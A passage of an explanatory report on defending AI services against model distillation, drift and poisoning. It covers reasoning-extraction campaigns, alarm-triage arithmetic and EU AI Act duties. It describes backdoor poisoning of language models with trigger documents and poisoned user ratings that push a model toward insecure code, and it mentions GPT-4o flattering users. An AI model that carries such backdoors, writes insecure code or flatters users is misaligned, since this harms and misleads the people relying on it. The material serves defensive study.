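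Some of the advisory's details do not fit together. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September of that year. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may partly explain this. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

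OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI says that the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. The earliest activity it observed dates from the first week of July. The 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users came on 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation. It isn't clear how much of the early activity OpenAI noticed at the time, so these dates don't show how long detection took.

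OpenAI banned the accounts, fixed the flaw they had used, tightened its controls on new accounts and expanded its network monitoring. It attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but says it does not know whether all the activity was connected. Similar prompts are therefore some evidence that accounts share a technique, but weaker evidence that the people using them share an employer.

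### Making the copied data less useful

Finding accounts after they have collected the data is of limited help, so providers also try to keep the most useful data from them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%, and calls this "early evidence".

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. This figure can include only the distillers that Anthropic knows about or can estimate, and it leaves out final answers, which a copier can still collect with an ordinary account.

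*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an experiment by Anthropic in which a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. A model trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. Withholding the full reasoning lowered the copy's score by 8.6 points, a substantial loss but much less than a 90% to 99% reduction might suggest. The article doesn't include the model's score before distillation, so it is unclear how much either version gained from Claude.

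Anthropic restricts who can use stored reasoning and how. A two-stage classifier, similar in outline to the company's screens for weapons questions, blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying face stricter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

OpenAI reported similar work on 20 November. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), the company now bans whole networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week. OpenAI also found that models trained on full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries and final answers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the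 model's reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average for GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

That is a large improvement, but a low success rate offers less protection when attackers can easily make many attempts. If one attempt in 500 succeeded in real use, a million attempts would produce 2,000 successes. Quickly banning networks of accounts complements the lower success rate by reducing the number of attempts.

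### What legitimate users pay

Anthropic acknowledges that its defences also affect honest developers. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier context of a conversation with its newest models, so some developers have to change their software. The classifier also blocks a few legitimate requests, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged customers for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to requests, a developer who sends 50,000 a day could be charged for up to 50 that were blocked by mistake.

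Turning away distillers also costs the provider revenue, because they are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and that the company describes the lost revenue as meaningful.

An account ban can harm an honest user much more than a blocked request. On 8 November many people complained on social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts, often without an email. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that the complaints came mainly from users who had resold or shared access, but also from people with student accounts and some who said they had only used the service themselves. Users whose paid accounts shared a device or payment card had recently become easier to notice, because around 2 November OpenAI had begun to limit how many paid accounts could share one.

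OpenAI had not explained the bans when the article appeared, so the connection with distillation was a guess. The complaints can't be used to estimate a false positive rate, because some people who complained may have broken the rules and some wrongly banned users may not have complained. Banned users lost their saved prompts and unfinished work. In an earlier case, OpenAI took 11 days to restore the account of a security researcher it had banned by mistake.

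### What it means to break a defence

It is difficult to compare these defences because the companies report different things, including banned accounts, extracted tokens and success rates in internal tests. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a defence against distillation works only relative to a stated attacker. They describe the attacker with three quantities, written (Q, D, P):

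- Q, the query budget, is the number of times the attacker can query the model.
- D, the data budget, is the number of different prompts the attacker has.
- P, the interface profile, describes what the attacker can send to the model, how the provider processes the answers, and what comes back.

Anything the attacker does afterwards on private computers counts as free, because the provider cannot limit it. Q and D are separate because an attacker with few good prompts can send each one several times. Account bans and fees mainly reduce Q, while summarising the reasoning changes P. None of these measures does much to reduce D, although good prompts are expensive to produce in large numbers.

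Their case study is antidistillation sampling, which alters a model's answers to make them worse training material. Normally, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is the temperature. The defence changes this to

p(token) ∝ exp(z/τ + λ · Δ)

Here Δ estimates how much training on that token would harm a copy, and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ = 0, sampling is normal. A larger λ harms the copy more but also makes the original's answers worse. In the settings that Libon and colleagues focus on, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the original's by 20%.

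The original evaluation assumed that the attacker sent each prompt once and trained on the answers without processing them. Libon and colleagues reused its models and its 5,231 school mathematics problems. They found that simple processing of the collected answers, with no extra queries, made the copy significantly more accurate than the original evaluation had found. They also varied the number of queries and one feature of the interface, and concluded that whether the defence seems to work depends on what the evaluation assumes about the attacker.

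By this standard, OpenAI's 0.2% describes its resistance to the attackers it tested, which according to 新智元 were six AI models. Anthropic's estimate comes from real campaigns, but those attackers may still be adapting. Libon and colleagues warn that an overestimated defence could do more harm than no defence, because it draws attention and investment away from better ones.

Their results also matter for the agencies' advice to alter answers subtly. If the provider suspects the wrong customer, that customer gets worse answers without knowing why. This would look like the unexplained declines in quality that users of Claude and Codex complained about. If the provider blocked the request instead, the customer would at least know that something was wrong.

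### How far to believe the accusations

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms, but its February post includes no data that others could use to test them. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI told him it would share nothing more "for security reasons", which is a reasonable concern, since details would help the next campaign avoid detection. Johnson also asked Moonshot for comment, but his article includes no reply.

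The accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot are more credible because Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have all made them. These sources are not fully independent, though, because the companies share technical indicators with each other and with the authorities, so a mistake by one could spread to the rest. It is also easier to show that accounts belong together than to show who ordered the work, particularly when the requests came through a proxy service. Metadata that traces accounts to named researchers, as Anthropic reports for DeepSeek, would be much stronger evidence.

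An AI company's staff can use a rival's model for purposes other than distillation. The agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development, which may have violated Anthropic's terms but is different from training a model on Claude's answers. A count of exchanges is therefore an uncertain measure of how much training data a company obtained.

The accusers also have commercial and political interests, since they compete with the companies they name and use the findings to argue for policies that would hold those companies back. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, because copying on this scale also requires such chips and because the copied abilities make Chinese progress look more independent than it is. OpenAI has also asked Congress for legislation and stricter export controls, according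 to 新智元. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* treats the complaints with irony ("data theft—yes, you read that right"), presumably because AI companies have trained their models on other people's work.

Anthropic also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. This is plausible, since a copier who wants coding skill has little reason to copy refusals. It would be a concern even if the export argument were wrong, but its importance also depends on how much of a model's ability comes from distillation.

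The least certain part of the dispute is how much distillation contributed to the Chinese companies' models. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' development, whereas Anthropic's February post says their progress depends on it "in significant part". The experiments with full and summarised reasoning show that a rival's reasoning can improve a model, but not how much it improved DeepSeek's R1 or Moonshot's Kimi. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies could do.

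## Deciding what an alarm means and how to respond

Operators rarely respond to an alarm by publicly accusing a rival company. More often, they have to decide whether one customer's odd traffic calls for any response. The answer depends on how common attacks are and how good the detector is.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a language model service tests a million account windows, each a batch of queries from one account, and 100 of them are extraction attacks. The detector catches all 100. Its false positive rate is 0.3%, the rate Liu and colleagues measured for their extraction detector, so it also flags about 3,000 of the 999,900 harmless windows. The operator gets about 3,100 alarms, and only 3.2% of them are real.

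The general rule is

odds that an alarm is real = odds of an attack before the alarm × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Before the alarm, the odds that a window is an attack are about 1 to 10,000. The alarm multiplies them by 1/0.003, or about 333, which gives 1 to 30. The alarm is strong evidence, but an attack is still unlikely because the initial probability was so small. If one window in 100 were an attack, the same alarm from the same detector would be right 77% of the time.

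At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing all 3,100 would take one person about 65 working days. A second check can shorten the list. If it confirms 90% of the 100 real attacks and 1% of the 3,000 false alarms, it misses ten attacks but leaves only 120 alarms, three in four of them real, which take 20 hours to review.

A second check works only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If one text-based test flags a customer's odd prompts, another probably will too. If the second check confirmed 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, 900 would remain and only 9% of the alarms would be real. Payment details or timing would therefore make a better second check than another measure of the same text.

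Waiting for more evidence helps in a similar way. Suppose each window is one account's traffic for a day, and the operator acts only on accounts that the detector flags on at least three days out of five. If false alarms occur at random, an honest account has a chance of about 10 × 0.003³ of being flagged that often, and the operator should expect fewer than one such account among all 999,900. But some honest accounts are unusual every day. If about 1,000 such accounts cause a third of the false alarms, all of them will meet the three-day threshold, and again only 9% of the remaining alarms will be real. The operator can at least review these accounts once and record what they do.

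Waiting also gives someone copying the model three more days to collect answers. When a campaign replaces its accounts within hours, the operator can't gather enough evidence from any single account and has to pool it across linked accounts.

### Telling drift from attack

Once an alarm seems to reflect a real change, the operator can look for its cause. It makes sense to begin with the cheapest checks:

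1. Look for an ordinary explanation, such as a data fault, a software release, a holiday or a new customer. Its timing and size have to fit. A product launch at noon can't explain a jump at nine.
2. Find out which accounts produced the change. Remove the ones that contribute most and run the test again. If the alarm disappears without ten accounts out of 100,000, customers in general have not changed their behaviour.
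3. Compare the queries with each other. Near-identical queries suggest a program, and many small variations on one input suggest a search.
4. Compare the queries with the model's decision boundary, the point at which its answer changes. Honest customers don't know where the boundary is, so their queries have little reason to gather beside it.
5. Label a random sample of the changed traffic and another of the rest, and compare the model's accuracy on each. A fall needs fixing whatever caused it. If accuracy has not fallen, the change may be harmless drift, but it may also be extraction, which does not make the answers worse.

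The second check can be difficult because one service may keep its records in several places. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the problems of monitoring. Finding an ordinary explanation also does not rule out an attack at the same time.

#### Small payments at a new merchant

Suppose payments under €2 rise overnight from 3,000 a day to 9,000, and nearly all the extra payments go to a bicycle-hire company that started taking payments that morning. The extra payments may be for ordinary hires, or criminals may be using the company to test stolen cards, since they need a merchant that accepts small amounts.

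The individual payments are more informative. About 5,400 of the extra 6,000 come from local cards, many of which are used twice a day at commuting times, and the classifier gives these payments low fraud scores. The other 600 come from cards issued in many countries, each used once, and most of these payments score just below the classifier's threshold for blocking.

Disputes would take weeks to arrive, so the payment company checks 100 payments from each group with the card issuers. In the smaller group, 68 involve stolen cards. None do in the larger group's sample, although the fraud rate in that group could still be as high as 3%, or about 160 payments. So the launch is real, and somebody is taking advantage of it. About a third of the payments in the smaller group are honest, perhaps from tourists, so an extra identity check on that group's cards would be better than blocking them.

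#### A weekend of physics questions

Suppose forty new accounts at the language model service send 30,000 physics questions over a weekend, all in one template that asks for full working. They belong to a tutoring company that plans to launch an app on Monday. An honest launch and an extraction attack would both produce such concentrated, repetitive traffic. Neither accuracy nor closeness to a decision boundary helps tell them apart. The nearest thing to a decision boundary here is the line between answering and refusing, and school physics questions are far from it.

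The content of the queries gives some clues. Students misspell words, ask follow-up questions and tend to get stuck on the same topics, while someone collecting training data might cover the syllabus evenly and ask each question once. But a company preparing a bank of model answers would do that too. It might also plan to train a small tutoring model on those answers, and then the queries would be distillation even though the app is genuine.

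The provider cannot tell the customer's purpose from the log, so a ban would be hard to justify. The provider can ask the customer how it will use the answers, check the reply against the terms of use, and rate-limit the accounts in the meantime.

### When an attacker causes the drift

Drift and attack are not always alternatives. Researchers use the term adversarial concept drift for a change that somebody produces in order to defeat a model. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) gives three features that set it apart from ordinary drift:

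- Only the malicious examples change.
- The change depends on the deployed classifier, because the attacker learns about it before trying to evade it.
- The change is always aimed at making the classifier perform worse.

The gift-card fraud would qualify if the ring had picked gift cards because the classifier approves them. Without labels, an operator cannot easily tell whether only the fraudulent payments have changed or whether accuracy has fallen. It is easier to test whether the suspicious payments depend on the classifier, because the payment company could change the classifier's threshold and see if they change in response. A holiday trend would continue, while a fraud ring would probably adjust. During the test, a stricter threshold would block more honest customers, and a looser one would let more fraud through.

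An attacker can also target the process that detects drift and adapts to it. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) proposes a taxonomy of such attacks for models that keep learning from a stream. In an instance-based attack, the attacker inserts bad examples that hinder or exaggerate the model's adaptation to a real change. In a concept-based attack, the attacker inserts a false concept, which can misguide or cancel the adaptation. The attacker may also insert examples that contradict a real change while it is under way. The paper treats random noise separately because it has no such purpose.

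The paper also argues that the usual drift measures and tests are very sensitive to any disturbance in the data and "offer no robustness to poisoning attacks". The claim about sensitivity is too strong for drift tests in general, since the best simple test in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments missed light noise nine times out of ten. But the lack of robustness is consistent with what Liu and colleagues found. When they contaminated their reference data, their detector began to flag clean traffic and let the attack through.

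False alarms can also be useful to an attacker. The 2020 paper warns that adversarial drift is particularly dangerous when only some of the data has labels, because it can make the operator waste scarce resources. If checking an alarm takes 1,500 labels, an attacker who provokes twenty alarms uses up 30,000. An operator can limit the damage by reserving part of the labelling budget for random samples and never using that part to check alarms.

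### Choosing a response

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Let p be that probability, L the loss that the response prevents if there is an attack, and H the harm it does if the customer is honest. On average, the response does more good than harm if

p · L > (1 − p) · H, or p > H / (H + L)

Suppose banning an account would prevent a €5,000 loss if the alarm is real but cost an honest business €2,000 if it is false. The ban is worthwhile only if the alarm is at least 29% likely to be real. Temporarily slowing the account might prevent €1,000 of the loss and cost an honest customer €20, so a 2% probability is enough. In the first example, where an alarm has a 3% chance of being real, the operator could slow every flagged account immediately and ban only after the second check has raised the probability to 75%. Customers bear most of the harm from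 a mistaken response, so an operator that counts only its own costs will ban too readily.

| Response | Where it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Ambiguous alarms with serious consequences | Staff time, delay, and a stranger reading customers' data |
| Slower service or lower limits | Attacks that need many queries | Heavy honest users have to wait |
| Less detailed outputs | Attacks that use confidence values or reasoning | Customers lose information they may need |
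| Altered answers | Copying | Honest customers get worse answers without knowing it |
| Ban | Well-established abuse | Severe for an honest customer, while attackers can open new accounts |
| Rollback to an earlier version | A fault or poisoned data in a recent update | The operator loses the update's improvements |
| Retraining | Lasting drift | Labels, testing, and the risk of learning from an attacker |

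If the operator makes outputs less detailed across the whole service, every user is affected. A shop may use the fraud classifier's confidence to choose which payments to check by hand, which it couldn't do if it received only "approve" or "block". The 2022 edition of the NCSC principles devotes a principle to this trade-off between security and the detail of a model's output. Tramèr and colleagues found that removing confidence values makes copying a model much slower but does not prevent it.

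Altering answers is a poor response to a weak alarm. If the provider altered the answers in all 3,100 flagged windows, it would spoil the data of 100 attackers but also the work of 3,000 honest customers.

Rollback works when the operator's own change caused the problem, as with two of Anthropic's faults in 2025. It does little when the world has changed, because last month's fraud classifier would approve the same fraudulent gift cards. Retraining can correct for such a change only if the new data is labeled correctly.

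The operator can also reduce its reliance on the model while it investigates. NCSC advises designers to plan for a spike in the error rate, and suggests rules outside the model that limit its effect on the rest of the system. For example, the payment company could temporarily cap spending on each new card, whatever the classifier's output. NCSC acknowledges that such controls may make the model less useful.

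### When the flagged customer is honest

A wrongly blocked payment is usually a nuisance, since the cardholder can try another card or call the bank, but a wrongly closed account can stop a small company's product from working, and the company may have no other supplier ready. If the provider in the first example automatically banned every flagged account, about 3,000 windows of legitimate activity would lead to bans. Even if only one in ten led to an appeal, the provider would have 300 appeals to answer.

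Customers can't appeal effectively unless they know that the operator has acted against them and roughly why. A notice such as "Your traffic resembled automated collection of answers" gives an honest customer something to respond to without revealing the detector's threshold. Someone who did not make the original decision should then review the evidence and have the power to reverse that decision. While they wait, customers need to be able to download their data, and a business with a live product may need limited service.

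European law requires some of this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and in many such cases the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The regulation protects individuals, so a company that loses its account may have only its contract to rely on.

Appeals also provide labels for the detector, but they are not a random sample. An operator that wants to know its false positive rate would do better to have staff review randomly chosen bans, including uncontested ones.

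### How much of the log an investigator can read

Someone may have to read customers' prompts to decide whether an alarm is real. These prompts can contain personal data, and under the GDPR an operator needs a legal basis to use such data and may not keep it longer than its purpose requires. The limit on keeping data complicates monitoring because the operator often can't say in advance which old queries an investigation will need.

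Some providers also agree with business customers not to store prompts or answers at all. A detector can still examine these queries as they pass through, and the operator may be able to keep counts, times and scores. But nobody can later check an alarm against the original text or run a better detector on old traffic. If an honest customer appeals, the evidence that would clear the account no longer exists. Keeping only embeddings is not a complete solution, because an embedding can reveal a good deal about the text behind it.

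Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024, is meant to show patterns of use without exposing conversations. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. A language model writes a title and description for each group.
4. Clio hides groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, so that analysts see only patterns that many people share.

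Anthropic has used Clio to find networks of spam accounts in which no single conversation looked clearly abusive. Others have since tried related methods. In a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues had software classify the messages so that no researcher read them. *Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the published result.

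These methods work better for campaigns spread over many accounts than for attacks from one account. The minimum group size protects an individual's privacy, but it hides a lone attacker whose queries resemble nobody else's. A language model can also misdescribe a group or leave a private detail in a summary. An operator could use summaries to find suspicious groups, then let a few trained staff read a small sample of conversations, with a record of who read what and why. This approach would not cover customers whose text nobody stored.

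### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act requires logging, monitoring and reporting, but most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and lawmakers have postponed the central ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start of the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the required standards had come out by then.

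| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Developers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Monitor use, keep logs, suspend use if there is a risk (Article 26) | Organisations that use high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Run a monitoring system after release (Article 72) | Developers of high-risk systems | Formally August 2026, in effect with the high-risk rules |
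| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Developers of high-risk systems | Formally August 2026, in effect with the high-risk rules |
| Track and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Since August 2025 |

The dates for Articles 72 and 73 are confusing because neither article is in the postponed part of the Act. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial guide, therefore gives 2 August 2026 for incident reporting. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates. The bank's reading makes more sense, since the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until those dates.

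Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, users of a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using it. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

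Developers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a written monitoring plan but sets no accuracy thresholds or test methods. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, which leaves developers three months before the first deadline.

A drift alarm alone does not require an incident report under the EU AI Act, which reserves "serious incident" for malfunctions that lead to grave consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. But the malfunction can be a fall in accuracy. The law firm Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* notes that the Commission's draft guidance includes misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy among its examples of malfunctions.

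The European Commission's *Article 73* generally gives a developer up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer can send an incomplete report first. It must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. An engineer who retrains a failing model to see whether the problem goes away could therefore break the law if the authorities haven't been told. It would be sensible to keep an exact copy of the faulty version and its logs before any rollback.

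Most of these duties probably don't apply to the payment-fraud classifier, because Annex III exempts AI that detects financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring. The language model's developer may already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that this duty covers powerful general-purpose models that the Act classes as having systemic risk. The law firm adds that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

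### What the UK code asks

Under the British government's voluntary AI cyber security code, operators should log what the system and its users do so that they can investigate incidents. The ETSI standard's provisions on analysing those logs are based on the code's. Operators should also be able to restore a known good version after an attack, so they need to prepare for rollback in advance.

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* applies the code to several scenarios, including a fraud detection system and a company that sells access to a language model. The guide interprets "regularly" in the code according to risk, from continuous or daily checks for high-risk uses to quarterly or annual ones for the rest. Annual checks would be of little use against the attacks on small payments or the weekend of physics questions, so an operator of either service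 would have reason to choose continuous or daily checks.

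## What goes wrong when a model learns from live data

Retraining on recent data is the usual fix for drift. If honest customers begin to buy gift cards from new phones, a fraud classifier trained only on last year's payments will keep misclassifying these purchases until the payment company retrains it on this year's. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes retraining as current practice for medical models that have got worse over time.

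The other advantage NCSC sees in retraining is that a model that keeps changing is harder to attack. NCSC gives no measurements, and the advantage may be small, since an input that fools one version may well fool the next.

Retraining can make a model worse even when the data is clean. NCSC warns that a retrained model can "forget" correct behaviour. If the payment company retrains only on last month's payments and few of them were for airline tickets, the new version may be less accurate on ticket payments than the old one. NCSC adds that an attacker could cause such forgetting deliberately. The larger dangers are that attackers supply some of the data, that honest users reward the wrong behaviour, and that the model's own decisions change the data it learns from.

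### Deliberate poisoning

The best-known case is the chatbot Tay, which the NCSC uses as its example. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. But users had told Tay to repeat some of the worst messages, which requires no learning, so the case is weaker evidence about retraining than its fame suggests.

Spam filters are a clearer example, because they have to keep learning from new mail and spammers write much of it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) lists spam detection among the applications where researchers had already demonstrated effective attacks.

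An attacker can poison a spam filter without false labels. Suppose the word "invoice" appears in 1,000 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, so a filter that counts words estimates that 4.8% of messages with that word are spam. The attacker then sends 2,000 spam messages containing "invoice" and other ordinary business words, and the recipients correctly mark them as spam. The word now appears in 2,050 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, so the filter's estimate rises to 67% and real invoices start to land in the junk folder.

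### How far an attacker can move an average

Kloft and Laskov calculated how much damage poisoning can do to one of the simplest detectors that keep learning. The detector stores the average of all the normal queries it has seen, called the centre, and flags any query more than a distance r from the centre. Each query it accepts becomes part of the average. The attacker wants to move the centre far enough that a harmful query counts as normal. Kloft and Laskov assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the detector and its current centre.

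Suppose the detector starts with n points and never discards any. An accepted point moves the centre most if it lies at the very edge of the normal region, a distance r away. The first such point is one of n + 1, so it moves the average by r/(n + 1). The next one moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points, the total shift D, measured in radii, is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

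The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x from n to n + i, which is ln(n + i) − ln(n). Turned around, it gives the number of attack points needed for a shift of D:

i ≥ n · (e^D − 1)

With 1,000 starting points, a shift of one radius takes about 1,718 attack points. The number needed grows exponentially with the distance, as Nelson and Joseph first showed in 2006.

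However, a detector that never discards data also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate drift. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied detectors with a fixed memory. In the simplest version, each new point gets a weight of 1/n and the older data shares the remaining weight. An attack point at the edge then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, so D = i/n. The table compares the two detectors for n = 1,000.

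| Shift of the centre | Attack points needed, nothing discarded | Attack points needed, fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

A long memory helps a great deal against large shifts but hardly at all against small ones, and an attacker may need only a small one. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of real attack on web servers, using web requests recorded at a German research institute. The attacks lay outside the normal region by only 0.06 to 0.18 of its radius.

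Replacing the most similar old point with each new one might seem safer, because it keeps the memory varied. In tests, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points. With 250 stored requests, every attack succeeded after the attacker had replaced at most 35% of them.

#### When honest data pulls back

These results assume that all the new data comes from the attacker. Now suppose that attack points make up a share v of the new data, and that the centre of the fixed-memory detector has already shifted by D radii. An attack point pushes it a further 1/n radii. An honest point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it pulls the centre back by D/n. The average change per new point is

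[v − (1 − v) · D] / n

An attacker who supplies a fraction v of the data can shift the centre by at most v/(1 − v) radii on average, however long the attack lasts. At that distance, the push from the attacker's data balances the pull from the normal data. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and one who supplies 20% can move it by 0.25. Moving it a full radius takes half of all the data.

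By this formula, the 20 web attacks would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov simulated one attack that was predicted to need 15.2%, and it succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. Even at 5.5%, an attacker would have to send 55,000 queries a day to a service that gets a million, which would be expensive and conspicuous, but only 55 requests a day to a small website that gets 1,000.

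The formula also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. In practice, once the centre has moved, some honest points on the far side fall outside the normal region, so the detector rejects them and they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov prove that the limit rises only slightly if the operator stops the updates as soon as false alarms exceed a low level.

### When the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

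Honest data protects an average because every honest point offsets part of the attack's effect. It protects much less against a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it teaches the model almost nothing about how to respond to the trigger.

This may explain the results of Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set that were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text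 as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 training tokens.

Retraining on logs is closer to fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adjusts a finished model. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on data designed to make it answer harmful requests that came with a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests, so an operator who ran only those tests would not have noticed the attack. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public API.

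None of this shows that 250 documents could compromise a commercial model today. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex ones need more examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the safety training that developers do before release. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Their attacker could also write entire training examples, including the bad output, whereas a customer of a live service normally writes only the prompt.

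### Poisoned ratings

But a customer can rate the answer, and some providers train on those ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what an attacker can do with only prompts and ratings. The simulated attacker used prompts that led the model to give a false or insecure answer about as often as a normal one, then rated the bad answers up and the normal ones down. The main experiments used Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. The table shows how often the retrained model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

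| What the attacker promoted | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Hardly ever |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Hardly ever |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The difference between the last two columns matters because customers rarely give a model two answers to choose from. When the model answered freely, the false facts had almost no effect in training sets of up to 5,000 ratings, even when the attacker supplied 40% of them. With 10,000 ratings, half of them from the attacker, false statements appeared in 16% of answers, but an attacker is unlikely to supply that large a share of a provider's ratings.

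Insecure code is a more realistic danger. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. Their model could already write a web request without the security check, and 200 ratings were enough to make it usually do so. Scores on a test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so the test would not have revealed the change.

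As with backdoors, the number of bad ratings seemed to matter more than their share. With 100 bad ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. But this result also comes from having the model choose between two answers. When it wrote its own answers, the researchers again needed a very large share of bad ratings. They describe the effect as comparable under a second training method, but report a figure of only 11% for it.

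The experiments show that a user who cannot write the training answers can still influence them. When the false answers were put directly into the training set, the model repeated them in 93% of free answers, so lacking direct access seriously limited the attacker. The researchers tested only small open models in a simulated pipeline. A commercial provider might discard strange prompts or limit how many ratings it uses from one account, and outsiders cannot easily find out whether it does.

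### When honest approval misleads

Ratings can also cause harm when nobody is trying to cheat. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

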